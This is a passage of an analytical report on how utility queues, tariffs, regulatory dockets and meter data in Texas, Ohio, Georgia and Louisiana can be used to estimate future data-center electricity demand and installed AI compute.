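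Each utility can still calculate that a third of its requests led to a connection, and that rate is enough for its own forecast if nothing changes. The reason for the rate matters once conditions change. If one utility speeds up its connections, it could win campuses from the other two in the first case, but in the second there are none to win. If developers start applying to six utilities instead of three, the old rate of one-third will be twice the actual rate. The Texas queue has grown so fast that there is good reason to doubt that past rates still hold.

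Pooling the records lets ERCOT compare requests from utilities across its territory, but it cannot see the queues in Ohio or Virginia. Related companies may also apply under different names, which may be one reason ERCOT can request organizational charts and ownership documents from applicants that rely on an affiliate.

Texas has tried to get the information from developers themselves. In 2025, the state passed Senate Bill 6, which ordered new connection standards for large loads. The standards include financial and disclosure requirements meant to improve planning, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Developers now have to disclose "substantially similar interconnection requests", according to ERCOT's (2026) slides for the state regulator.

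The disclosure rule depends a good deal on developers' honesty. For most other requirements, ERCOT lists documents it could request as further proof, such as equipment purchase orders or a contract with a builder, but it lists none for this disclosure. The rule can also miss duplication that involves no dishonesty. If four developers each plan a campus hoping to attract the same AI company, none has filed a duplicate request, but at most one will get the tenant. ERCOT could catch some of these cases when it asks developers to confirm their end customer.

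Requiring a financial commitment discourages duplicate requests without anyone having to identify them. Developers in the current Texas process must post $50,000 per megawatt, which a lawyer for the state regulator described as an incentive to "rightsize" a project, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. A company that wants one 300 MW campus would have to post $15 million for one application in Texas or $45 million for three. If it needs only 200 MW, reducing its request would lower the amount by $5 million per site.

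### How Texas has corrected its figures

In April 2025, ERCOT discounted the utilities' projections based on its experience with recent projects. It moved every contracted or letter-backed large load back by 180 days. It counted data centers, other than cryptocurrency mines, at 49.8% of their requested megawatts. It then reduced the load from projects backed only by an officer's letter to 55.4%, the share of earlier letter-backed projects due in 2024 that had been connected and switched on.

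A 1,000 MW data center therefore counted as 498 MW if it had a contract and 276 MW (1,000 × 0.498 × 0.554) if it had only a letter.

These discounts are based on real outcomes, which makes them much better than taking requests at face value, but they have weaknesses. The 49.8% could be too low in the long run because some of the sites were new and may still have been adding servers. ERCOT's interval-meter data could show how the share changes as sites fill up. The 49.8% is also an average across sites, so a small data center counts as much as a very large one. The 55.4% counts a project that is six months late as a failure, even though ERCOT adjusts for delay separately. ERCOT also didn't say how many projects the averages were based on. One commissioner told ERCOT "I want to see your work" when the regulator discussed the adjusted forecast in June 2025, S&P Global reported.

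The 2026 forecast needed a new correction, and in May ERCOT offered the regulator two methods. The first was a realization rate. In 2025, utilities had listed computing projects that were due to start by March 1, 2026. ERCOT would find out how many had actually started and adjust the forecast accordingly. The second was to use the results of Batch Zero, a one-time study in which ERCOT assesses many large loads together instead of one by one.

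Batch Zero sorts requests by how far they have advanced. Base loads are mature projects that will get all the power they asked for without further study. Studied loads get the share of their request that ERCOT finds the grid can reliably serve. ERCOT leaves the rest for a later batch. On June 18, the regulator chose the base load figure for the forecast, as ERCOT and the regulator's staff had recommended (ERCOT newsletter, June 2026).

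Batch Zero measures how well developers have prepared. Preparation is useful evidence, particularly when developers have to put up money, but it does not give the probability that they will finish. A realization rate measures what developers have done, but it would have been based on projects due within about a year and used to adjust a forecast running to 2032, for a queue that had since grown enormously. ERCOT preferred Batch Zero partly because the industry had scrutinized its criteria more.

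Preliminary results in Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, a presentation to state legislators, give the position on July 28:

| Batch Zero status | Projects | GW | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 430 MW |
| Eligible, type not yet decided | 49 | 25 | 510 MW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 900 MW |
| Excluded: no dynamic model | 47 | 20 | 430 MW |
| Excluded: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 870 MW |

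The projects add up to 498 GW, of which about 205 GW is eligible. In June, ERCOT had expected only "roughly 100+ GW" to qualify. At this point eligibility depended on having the right studies and submitting a dynamic model, which describes how a site's demand would behave on the grid from moment to moment. ERCOT had yet to check the other evidence. Of the 290 models it had reviewed, it found only about 18% acceptable the first time.

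On average, base loads are about half the size of either studied loads or projects without a qualifying study. Data centers may be getting bigger, which would make the newest requests the largest. Developers may also request more power when they have committed less. These totals are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Basing the forecast on base loads removes most of the queue but doesn't correct for oversized requests. If ERCOT counts the 65 GW in full and sites keep drawing about half of what they requested, the forecast for this group will be about twice the actual load, even if developers complete every project.

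### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of data centers in the connection process before any more could move forward, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). ERCOT had planned to check a sample of Batch Zero projects. Before the study begins, it must now check all those that have not yet switched on, about 250 to 300 projects with some 200 GW of demand.

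ERCOT asks utilities and developers for evidence that each project meets the criteria for its category. This can include leases, equipment orders, construction contracts and proof of financial security. ERCOT also planned to visit some sites due to start soon. If it finds an inconsistency, the developer can explain it, but projects that fail or do not respond lose their place in Batch Zero. A separate review covers community impacts, including those of medium-sized data centers.

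The results are due on December 10, 2026. ERCOT sent utilities its conditional classifications on September 3 but gave no gigawatt totals (*Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). In late November, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page still described verification as a step to complete before final classification. The adjusted forecast, originally expected in mid-August, has to wait until verification is complete. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT has also told the regulator it will miss the April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study.

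The audit's results will show what share of relatively advanced projects could prove their claims. That share will probably be too high for the rest of the queue, since the audit leaves out the 294 GW that did not qualify. It also won't measure how many projects are completed, because a developer with a lease and a transformer on order can still run out of money.

The audit has also delayed some real capacity. In August, 17 large loads, most of them data centers, had completed every step except ERCOT's approval to switch on. Their combined peak is expected to reach 6,608 MW over five years. ERCOT paused approvals for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, but smaller ones could still connect. Analysts who use start dates in earlier filings to estimate when new compute in Texas comes online should allow for this pause.

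### The discount as a product

The corrections can be combined into one formula:

Expected peak demand = requested MW × share not duplicated × completion rate × share of the request drawn

The completion rate here is the fraction of distinct projects that developers finish. Utilities usually measure the fraction of requests that lead to a connection, which already accounts for duplicates. Suppose developers file 100 requests of equal size for 50 projects and finish 25 of the projects. The share not duplicated and the completion rate are both 50%, so 25% of the requested megawatts materialize. A utility's records would already give that 25%. Multiplying it by the share not duplicated would correct for duplicates twice and give 12.5%.

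ERCOT's 55.4% is the share of letter-backed projects that started up, so any duplicates among them already count as failures. A separate term for duplication would discount for them twice.

The table applies the full formula to the Texas queue of April 2026. About 440 GW of the queue was not yet operating, and counting 90% of that as data centers gives 396 GW.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
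| Data center requests | 396 GW | 396 GW |
| Share not duplicated | 40% | 90% |
| Completion rate | 10% | 60% |
| Share of the request drawn | 50% | 80% |
| **Expected peak demand** | **8 GW** | **171 GW** |

The range for duplication is a guess. The high completion rate is a little above ERCOT's figure for letter-backed projects, and the low rate accounts for the portion of the queue that has no studies. The lower value for the share drawn is ERCOT's 49.8%, and the upper value allows for sites whose draw increases later.

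The high result is more than 20 times the low one. If the errors are independent, combining them as in the previous section gives a middle value of about 37 GW and a range of 13 to 101 GW. The completion rate accounts for almost four-fifths of the remaining variance. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a speculative rush would probably increase both duplicates and failures. For comparison, Rosenberg and colleagues counted 29.3 GW of Texas data center projects under construction or in planning in July 2025.

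A base load is much more likely to go ahead than a project without studies, so treating all requests in the queue alike discards information. The next table uses the Batch Zero groups from July and combines duplication and completion into one rate per request.

| Group | Requested | Requests completed | Share drawn | Expected peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 65 GW | 55–90% | 50–80% | 18–47 GW |
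| Studied or undecided | 139 GW | 20–55% | 50–80% | 14–61 GW |
| Excluded | 294 GW | 0–20% | 50–80% | 0–47 GW |
| **Total** | **498 GW** | | | **32–155 GW** |

The completion rates are again judgments. Base loads should have a completion rate at least as high as that of the letter-backed projects of 2024, which had no signed agreement. The total covers every type of large load, including some that already operate, so it isn't directly comparable with the first table. The high end is now about five times the low end instead of 20 times. Even the highest value in every row gives a total only a little over half of the 282 GW of growth in ERCOT's preliminary forecast.

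### Planning for the high figure

Utilities have a reasonable case for planning on more demand than they expect. ERCOT says developers can now build large loads, some of which need as much power as a major Texas city, faster than planners can study and approve the lines to serve them. A utility that waits until it is sure of the demand may finish the line years after the customer needed it. If it builds too early, later customers may still use the line. Some utilities also expect substantial real growth. CenterPoint forecasts that its load will rise 50% by the end of 2029, mostly from data centers, and considers 14 GW likely to be eligible for Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

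Critics reply that someone has to pay for the lines if the customers never come. Senate Bill 6 was partly meant to reduce such stranded costs, and Abbott has told regulators to make data centers pay for the transmission they need. Landowners along the routes of new high-voltage lines also object. The utilities that supply the demand figures have a conflict of interest, because regulated utilities generally earn a return on what they invest and so can gain from high figures.

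The utilities' argument about timing justifies a margin above the expected demand, but not a forecast of more than four times the record peak, which few in the Texas industry found credible enough for market planning. An inflated queue also hinders the projects that the utilities want to serve, because planners have to find them among hundreds of requests. Charging for a place may be the quickest way to shorten the queue. AEP Ohio's pipeline of data center projects shrank sharply after developers had to make financial commitments.

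## Contracts, tariffs and regulatory dockets

Much of the public evidence on AEP Ohio's shrinking pipeline comes from case 24-508-EL-ATA at the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio. AEP Ohio opened the case in May 2024 to ask for a data center tariff, a published set of prices and conditions for all such customers. The commission announced its approval in July 2025 (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio had stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023, and Google complained in the case that the utility took more than a year to tell the commission.

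### What a docket contains

A case usually starts with the utility's application. Other parties then join. In Ohio, they included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Walmart, several manufacturers' groups and the state's consumer advocate. Each side files written testimony and can question the others through discovery. The Ohio parties had five business days to answer each other's questions. Lawyers cross-examine the witnesses at a hearing, and the commission issues an order that summarises the evidence and decides the case.

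| Document | What it can show about compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecast | Expected data center demand by year | May include projects without contracts |
| Special contract with one customer | Contracted capacity, length and minimum bill | Often confidential |
| Ramp schedule | When a site's capacity will step up | Set years before the servers arrive |
| Testimony | Existing demand and signed contracts | Written to win the case |
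| Discovery answers | The assumptions behind a forecast | Not always in the public file |

The order is often the best place to start. The Ohio order is also in a Florida docket, because Walmart (2025) attached it to a motion in a rate case there. The order cites an AEP Ohio witness who put peak demand in central Ohio at about 4,000 MW, including 600 MW from data centers. The company had signed agreements for another 4,400 MW by 2030, of which 4,000 MW was for data centers. Of the data center figures, only the 600 MW represents equipment that was already running.

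Testimony needs some care because the witnesses work for parties with a stake in the outcome. AEP Ohio, which wanted to show that data centers differ from other large customers, said in its application that data center load factors often exceed 95%. The study funded by CloudHQ gives a typical range of 80–90%. Amazon's witness, who wanted lower minimum charges, testified that data centers plan for the worst case and usually peak below their design load.

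Forecasts in dockets can be too low as well as too high. A group of electricity retailers pointed out that AEP Ohio's long-term forecast of March 2023 showed almost no growth, even though the company stopped signing up data centers that month because it had so many requests. AEP Ohio replied that it avoids reporting overly speculative load.

### What the public version leaves out

Companies most often ask commissions to keep customer names, exact loads and start dates confidential. Under Ohio law, information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. This protection normally expires after 24 months unless a party asks for an extension. Starting in July 2027, the commission could therefore release material it sealed in July 2025, including workpapers from a manufacturers' group, so analysts may find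 new information if they recheck old dockets.

Regulators can see more than the public can. Since January 2025, Georgia's commission has required Georgia Power to file each new large-load contract in full within 30 days of signing, though the company can still ask for confidentiality. *Get a Load of This*, a guide for regulators from the energy nonprofit RMI (Sward, Shwisberg and colleagues, 2025), warns that forecasts can rely on inaccessible data, which makes it impossible to check them for bias.

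Redaction usually leaves totals visible, and a total for only a few sites can reveal a good deal about them. In a letter to its customers, AEP Ohio (2025) reported study requests for 36 data center sites totaling 13,022.7 MW, of which 32 sites and 9,807.7 MW were in central Ohio. The other four sites therefore totaled 3,215 MW, an average of about 800 MW each. According to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*, developers later signed contracts for exactly 800 MW outside central Ohio. Those contracts could well be for a single campus, though two or three smaller ones would give the same total.

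### The terms of the Ohio tariff

The commission had to choose between two settlements. The technology companies and their allies proposed terms for all customers above 50 MW, with shorter commitments and lower minimum charges. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the consumer advocate proposed stricter terms for data centers alone. The commission chose the stricter version, with a small change to the collateral rules, and it took effect on July 23, 2025. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page gives the main terms:

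| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Size | New data centers or expansions above 25 MW |
| Land | The developer must own, lease or have an option on the site |
| Study fee | $10,000 to $100,000, depending on size |
| Ramp | Up to four years, starting at 50% or more of contracted capacity |
| Length | The ramp period plus eight years |
| Minimum billing | Up to 85% of contracted capacity |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, unless the customer has strong credit and ample cash |
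| Early exit | Possible five years after the ramp, for three years of minimum charges |
| Cancellation | The customer repays the full cost of local construction |

A minimum-billing clause sets the lowest demand for which a customer pays each month, however little it uses. The Ohio formula starts lower for small sites and reaches its 85% limit at about 117 MW, so a campus with a 300 MW contract pays for at least 255 MW. If the campus peaks at 150 MW, it pays for 105 MW that it doesn't use. The previous tariff had a 65% minimum, according to the law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio’s Data Center*, so the same campus would have paid for only 45 MW of unused capacity.

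This gives developers a good reason to request only what they need, so a contract on these terms is better evidence of future demand than a request. But the terms also make the bill a worse guide to how many chips are running. If the campus pays the minimum, an analyst knows only that its demand was 255 MW or less, and the building could be half empty or nearly full.

In the same docket, a witness for the data center industry calculated that 6,407 MW of new load, with a 60% minimum, would bring in transmission charges with a present value of at least $2.097 billion over eight years. That is about $545,000 for each megawatt billed. At that rate, the 300 MW campus would be billed for at least 255 MW, or $139 million, and would need about $70 million or more in collateral if it didn't qualify for the exemption. AEP Ohio objected that the witness had assumed constant rates, so these figures are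 approximate.

A large AI company could afford this fairly easily, since the chips for a 300 MW campus cost billions of dollars, but a developer with an option on farmland and no tenant probably could not.

### From 30 GW to 5.6 GW

AEP Ohio reported in its application that it had requests for more than 30,000 MW from over 50 customers at about 90 sites, none of which had a signed contract. Once the tariff took effect, developers had 45 days to pay for a formal study. Those who did received a service plan and contracts, which they had 60 days to sign.

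| Stage | All of AEP Ohio | Central Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Early requests, May 2024 | – | More than 30,000 MW |
| Study requests, September 2025 | 13,022.7 MW | 9,807.7 MW |
| New contracts, February 2026 | 5,642 MW | 4,842 MW |

About 16% of the megawatts requested in central Ohio led to a contract. Reports usually describe a fall from 30 GW to 5.6 GW, which gives about 19%, but the 30 GW was for central Ohio and the 5.6 GW includes 800 MW from elsewhere. The requested total had also grown by the time the sorting began. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation to the regional grid operator PJM, gives a queue of 38 GW in September 2025.

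The same presentation shows how easily a tariff can lead to a bad forecast. AEP's stated rule was to include only projects with a signed agreement, but it made an exception for the 13.0 GW of Ohio study requests. It multiplied them by 85%, the tariff's minimum-billing share, and added 11.1 GW to its long-term forecast. That share is the minimum a customer must pay for after signing, not an estimate of how many customers will sign. Customers ultimately signed for only 43% of the megawatts. Applying 85% to the signed contracts gives 4.8 GW, less than half of what AEP had added.

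AEP Ohio had also signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff, under looser terms. These make up about two-thirds of its 17,861 MW total. AEP Ohio argued in the case that the looser terms had encouraged data centers to sign up for more power than they needed, so an estimate should probably discount the older contracts more than the new ones.

### The manufacturers' objection

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, where the parties were still filing briefs in March 2026, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). The association argues that AEP Ohio never produced concrete evidence for its 30,000 MW figure, and wrote in its appeal that "mere speculation and conjecture is not evidence," as quoted in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*.

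The association is largely right about the 30,000 MW figure. AEP Ohio conceded during the case that this amount was not certain to appear, and said the whole purpose of the proceeding was to find out how much would. One opponent claimed that AEP Ohio had admitted it could not tell committed customers from speculative ones.

The commission's order doesn't confirm that all 30,000 MW of requests were real, because a small fraction of them would have been enough to support its decision. AEP Ohio's peak load was 9,388 MW in 2023, and its planners had found that adding 1,500 MW to a 10,000 MW load would overload lines and cause voltage problems. Opponents complained that the only study results in the record were a one-page summary of three scenarios, but the commission accepted the summary.

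In a statement quoted by The Marietta Times, the association's president said that AEP had never used the 30,000 MW as a planning forecast, so the smaller contract total had not reduced its actual load forecast. The nonprofit RMI gives the tariff more credit. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports that AEP Ohio's forecast for 2030 fell by about a third after the tariff, to 7.6 GW. AEP Ohio may have removed unsigned projects because of the tariff, but one can't tell from the 7.6 GW how many developers accepted the new terms. AEP's presentation gives the same figure for 2030 and includes load from study requests only from 2031 onward.

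AEP Ohio's figures have had other problems. In March 2026, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) reported that the commission's staff had found projected data center demand counted more than once in a filing on transmission charges. The association says AEP Ohio accepted the corrected numbers. Rules for developers would not catch this kind of duplication, because it happens in the utility's own spreadsheets.

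### Why the projects dropped out

AEP Ohio said that its tariff had filtered out "more speculative or uncertain" projects. This is plausible, particularly for the first step. A $100,000 study fee is trivial for a 300 MW campus, for which the Texas process would require $15 million. A developer who wouldn't pay it may have had no site, no tenant or a better offer elsewhere. But the commission had already approved the other terms, so some developers may have left because they knew what they would have to sign next.

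The second step is harder to interpret. Developers paid to study 7,381 MW for which they then didn't sign contracts. There are at least four possible reasons:

- They were also applying to other utilities and chose another site.
- They had no tenant or financing.
- They had a real project but found the terms too costly.
- They had a real project but could not wait for the power.

The last reason may have been important. AEP Ohio told all 36 applicants in its letter that it could not reliably serve them until a new high-voltage line was finished, around the last quarter of 2031. Some applicants in central Ohio would also need a second project, with a planning date of 2033. Neither date is much use to an AI company that wants to install chips in 2027, whatever the price.

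Developers signed for 49% of the studied megawatts in central Ohio and 25% elsewhere, even though every applicant outside central Ohio had the earlier date. This is at most weak evidence that the wait was not decisive, because only four sites were outside central Ohio, and one or two decisions could account for the whole difference.

Future compute depends heavily on whether the 7,381 MW moved to other states or never had a tenant. At the GB200 conversion used earlier, that capacity could power up to about 3 million chips. Developers who found the terms too costly could build anywhere, including at sites with their own gas turbines, where utility sales figures would not capture their electricity use.

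AEP Ohio's own records can't show whether developers of the unsigned sites also asked other utilities for service. *Utility Planning Best Practices* (2025), a report by the consultancy Charles River Associates for the utility Ameren Missouri, notes that developers often withhold this information. Tracking each unsigned site would help, but the public record gives only their combined load.

### Pipelines by contract stage

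Some utilities report how far each part of their pipeline has advanced, which is much more useful than a single total. Dominion in Virginia tracks three milestones, according to Charles River Associates. A developer first signs a letter authorising engineering work on a substation, then one authorising construction, and finally an electric service agreement, with each committing the developer further. These milestones show progress on the electricity supply, though, and a substation can be finished before the servers are installed.

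Georgia Power files public quarterly reports on its large-load pipeline. Charles River Associates reports that the pipeline was about 52 GW in early 2025, including 8.3 GW from committed customers. By May 2026 it exceeded 68 GW, roughly four times the utility's record peak demand. RMI found that more than 60 GW of this was still in technical review and had no binding commitments, which leaves around 8 GW at a later stage.

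The pipeline therefore grew by about 16 GW, or nearly a third, in a little over a year, while the committed part seems to have stayed about the same. The comparison is inexact because the two sources may define commitment differently and cover different periods. Even so, an analyst who followed only the total would have missed that committed capacity, which is firmer evidence, appears to have hardly grown.

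Georgia Power also tries to estimate how much load the uncommitted projects will add. Its model runs thousands of simulations in which each project has one probability of choosing Georgia and another of choosing Georgia Power as its supplier. For example, if a 500 MW project has a 50% chance of choosing the state and then a 60% chance of choosing the utility, its expected load is 250 MW for Georgia and 150 MW for Georgia Power. Neither probability matters much for a national estimate of compute, since a project that goes to Ohio still installs its chips. Most utilities combine these factors into one discount, so it is an advantage that Georgia Power keeps the probabilities separate, though they still rest partly on the utility's impressions from talking to customers.

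Stage names can mislead analysts who compare utilities. In Ohio, a customer that signs a letter of agreement mainly agrees to repay local construction costs if it cancels, while the minimum bill is set in the electric service agreement. AEP told PJM that 77% of its projects through 2030 had service agreements and 23% had only letters. In Texas, AEP's utility has 36 GW under letters of agreement, up from 13 GW the previous fall, Utility Dive reports. If analysts added those 36 GW to the load under Ohio's service agreements and called the total "contracted", they would combine quite different commitments.

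### A docket for one campus

A docket about a single data center can avoid some of these problems because the customer is known. In October 2024, Entergy Louisiana asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas-fired power plants, mainly to supply a Meta data center in Richland Parish. The commission approved them in August 2025, in docket U-37425.

| Fact | What it suggests about compute | What is missing |
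|---|---|---|
| The customer is Meta | Mostly Nvidia chips, judging by Meta's past purchases | Chip models and numbers |
| The campus is for AI | An AI share close to 100% | Any other computing on the site |
| The plants total 2,262 MW | A very large site | IT power and peak PUE |
| The plants are due in 2028 and 2029 | Much of the growth comes late in the decade | When Meta will install servers |

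If the campus could use all 2,262 MW and had a peak PUE of 1.2, it could power about 900,000 GB200 chips. This figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate. Power plants need maintenance and utilities keep some capacity in reserve, so the campus might use less than the plants can produce. Entergy can also supply the campus from the rest of its system, so it might use more. And by 2028 Meta will be buying newer chips.

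Compared with the Ohio totals, this case removes most of the uncertainty about the AI share and who will own the chips, but the number of chips remains almost as uncertain. Permits for the buildings and their generators can help estimate that number.

### Using contracts to date future compute

Contracted capacity is most useful as a rough upper limit on the compute a site could hold at a given date. Under the Ohio tariff, it is close to a hard limit on grid power, because AEP Ohio can ask the commission for permission to suspend service to a customer that exceeds its contract by more than 1 MW. On-site generation can supply power beyond that limit. A customer can also ask to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, so an analyst who tracks customers by name could count the same megawatts twice.

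The contract's ramp shows when contracted capacity is due to increase. If a 300 MW campus opened at the end of 2031 and took the full four years to ramp up, it would have at least 150 MW of contracted capacity in the first year, 195 MW in the second, 240 MW in the third and 270 MW in the fourth. It would reach 300 MW around the end of 2035. A customer can also choose a shorter ramp or none.

Published start dates need checking against the utility's own documents. New Project Media gives in-service dates "by 2030" for the 5,642 MW of new contracts, which conflicts with AEP Ohio's letter. The letter is the better source because in it AEP Ohio explains which line has to be built first. Past delays between contract and service may also no longer be a reliable guide, because AEP says that customers now sign service agreements years in advance instead of just before a project starts.

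Distant dates also make the conversion to compute much less certain. If all 5,642 MW went to AI using GB200 racks at a peak PUE of 1.2, it would support about 5.7 million H100-equivalents. Chips installed in 2032 should be far more efficient. At EPRI's assumed improvement of 33–52% a year, seven years of progress after 2025 would raise the total to between 42 million and 107 million. The contracts can't narrow that range or show how much of the capacity will go to AI.

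Contracts are an even weaker guide to present compute than to future compute. Data centers in central Ohio were drawing 600 MW at their peak, which corresponds to very roughly 30,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, using the earlier range for a region with an unknown AI share. AEP Ohio's contracts from before the tariff cover about 20 times as many megawatts, across a somewhat larger area. Converting those contracted megawatts into chips would count many buildings as installed compute before their construction had started.

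## Metered demand at operating data centers

Unlike a request or a contract, a meter registers substantial demand only once machines are running. The best public evidence from meters is the Texas study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which uses demand readings taken at short, regular intervals at 54 data centers. Each site's readings run from when it first took power to August 31, 2025, a period of between one and almost six years.

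The sample has only 6 hyperscale AI sites, along with 28 hyperscale cloud sites, 13 cryptocurrency mines and 7 colocation sites, which rent space to many customers.

### From first power to working servers

A new data center can take power for months before it does any computing. To measure this delay, Rosenberg and colleagues counted the days from a site's first reading above zero to the point where its load stopped being trivial. They picked that point by eye and treated it as the start of IT operation.

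| Type of site | Sites | Mean days | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale cloud | 28 | 289 | 88 | 446 | 1,042 |
| Cryptocurrency mine | 13 | 141 | 42 | 132 | 305 |
| Colocation | 7 | 19 | 0 | 38 | 92 |
| Hyperscale AI | 6 | 248 | 0 | 686 | 800 |

Half of the cloud sites started within about three months, but one in ten took almost three years, so the mean is a poor estimate for any particular site.

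The mean is even more misleading for the AI sites. Their figures are consistent with four sites that started computing immediately and two that took 686 and 800 days, which gives a mean of 248 days even though no site took close to 248 days. Six sites are too few to show which pattern is normal for AI, but they do show that an analyst who assumes a site has working accelerators from its first day on the grid could be wrong by two years.

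The date in a developer's application is usually earlier than the actual start date. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) reported to ERCOT's board, in the presentation *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, that large loads due between 2022 and 2024 started about 220 days late on average, compared with the 180 days ERCOT used to adjust its forecast.

A cloud data center planned to open in January 2023 would get power in August with the average delay and start computing in November with the median wait. Its demand would keep growing for another year or two.

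### Demand as a share of approved capacity

Rosenberg and colleagues call their main measure of demand the "capacity factor", which they define as a site's highest demand on a given day divided by its approved connection capacity. The term normally refers to average output or use instead. If a site with a 100 MW connection peaks at 20 MW on Monday, its capacity factor that day is 20%, even if it averaged only 17 MW.

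By this measure, the sites averaged about 20% for their first 1,000 days of IT operation and rose gradually to 30% after about five and a half years. The highest level each site had reached so far, averaged across sites, rose over the first year or two and then leveled off between 40% and 50%.

At these sites, a 100 MW connection would peak at 20 to 30 MW on an ordinary day and 40 to 50 MW on the busiest day so far. Average demand is lower than the average daily peak, so the sites drew less than 20–30% of their approved capacity on average.

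This is less than one would expect from the 80–90% load factor that Bertolacini and colleagues call typical of data centers, compared with 30–40% for homes. If a site's peak is 40–50% of its connection, that load factor gives average demand of 32–45% of the connection. Part of the difference may come from comparing ordinary days with the highest demand since the site opened, whereas a load factor normally uses the peak of a single year. Demand at some of the Texas sites may also have been less steady than the industry usually describes.

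These percentages come from a chart that includes only sites with at least 4.5 years of IT operation, so every site in it must have started by early 2021, before Nvidia sold its first H100. At most four of the six AI sites can be in the chart, because the records go back less than six years and the two that were slow to start could not have reached 4.5 years of operation in that time. The chart also doesn't separate the types of site, so it gives no figure for AI sites alone.

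The rise from 20% to 30% also needs some caution, because sites start to drop out of the average after 4.5 years as their records end, leaving the oldest ones. If those sites were always busier than the rest, the average would rise even if demand didn't grow at any site.

ERCOT found that newer data centers, due in 2022–2024, peaked at 49.8% of their requested power. This is close to the 40–50% in the chart, although requested and approved capacity can differ, and it makes it less likely that only older sites have low peaks. But ERCOT's figure is an average for data centers in general, and large AI sites may well use more of their capacity. Epoch AI gives a much higher range for these sites, with average demand at 60–80% of the most the facility could draw, though that maximum excludes any part of the connection the facility isn't yet equipped to use.

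The choice of denominator also affects the study's own forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues measured peak demand as a share of approved connection capacity and multiplied it by the installed capacity of IT equipment and cooling. For the imaginary campus from the first section, peak demand of 240 MW is 60% of the 400 MW connection. Applying 60% to the 300 MW the facility could draw gives 180 MW, a quarter below the real peak.

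The forecast may understate demand if sites in Texas have much larger connections than they can use. It puts data center energy use in 2025 at 25,177 GWh, an average of 2.9 GW, which is 28% of the 10.2 GW of installed capacity in the same forecast.

### Why so much of the connection goes unused

Smith and colleagues attribute the low average use of connection capacity nationally, about 50%, to redundancy and maintenance. That is roughly twice the share in the Texas chart. If the national figure were 25%, the 192 TWh that American data centers used in 2024 would correspond to about 88 GW of connections instead of 44 GW. The Texas sites are too few and too old to settle the national figure, but they are a good reason not to treat 50% as a measurement.

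Smith and colleagues cite the energy analyst Tyler Norris, who argues in *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates* (2025) that many people mistake a high load factor for full use of capacity. A planner who applied a 90% load factor to the full capacity of a 500 MW site would expect it to use 3.9 TWh a year, but if the site peaks at 80% of its capacity, it would use only 3.2 TWh.

Norris gives several reasons why use may be low. An estimate of installed compute depends on whether the data center has installed chips that could draw the unused megawatts.

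An oversized grid connection usually doesn't show how many accelerators a data center has installed, because the extra power is for servers that the developer may add later. While a data center is ramping up, a building may have its full connection but only some of its racks. Operators also reserve power for backup equipment, which may not include any extra accelerators.

In other cases the chips are installed but draw less than their rated power, for instance because user demand varies through the day or because hardware fails. Norris cites Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which used up to 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with nearly 80% of the interruptions linked to hardware. One fault can stop a whole training job, leaving thousands of working chips idle until it restarts.

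Norris offers these as possible explanations but doesn't measure how much each contributes. The Texas readings can't distinguish between them either, because a half-empty building and a full but lightly used one can have the same demand. Ramp-up alone can't explain the Texas figures, though, because the average record peak stopped rising after about two years, at no more than half of the connection's capacity.

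### Separate and simultaneous peaks

Anyone adding up demand across sites has to choose between two kinds of peak. Suppose two data centers have these readings:

| | Tuesday | Thursday | Own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 100 MW | 80 MW | 100 MW |
| Site B | 60 MW | 90 MW | 90 MW |
| Total | 160 MW | 170 MW | 190 MW |

The sites' individual peaks sum to 190 MW, but their combined demand never exceeded 170 MW. Grid planners care mostly about the 170 MW, because the network had to supply it. The 190 MW figure is better for estimating the number of chips, since each site must have had enough equipment to reach its own peak.

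ERCOT publishes both totals for large loads approved to switch on. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) defines a large load by the combined peak demand of the facilities at one site, so several small buildings on a campus can reach the 75 MW threshold together. The totals leave out smaller data centers and include large loads other than data centers. The table gives figures from the February and March editions of ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). Both editions give the year of the readings as 2025, apparently by mistake.

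| 2026 | Approved to switch on | Sum of separate monthly peaks | Highest simultaneous demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 8,876 MW | 3,998 MW | 3,846 MW |
| March | 9,042 MW | 3,883 MW | 3,801 MW |

Simultaneous demand was only 2–4% below the sum of the separate peaks, so it makes little difference here which measure is used. Demand was much further below approved capacity, with the separate peaks in March adding up to 43% of the approved megawatts.

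Approved capacity rose by 166 MW between the two updates, while the separate peaks fell by 115 MW. The March slides date from the 13th, so they cover less than two weeks of that month, and some sites may not yet have had their busiest day. The lower peaks therefore do not necessarily mean that sites removed equipment.

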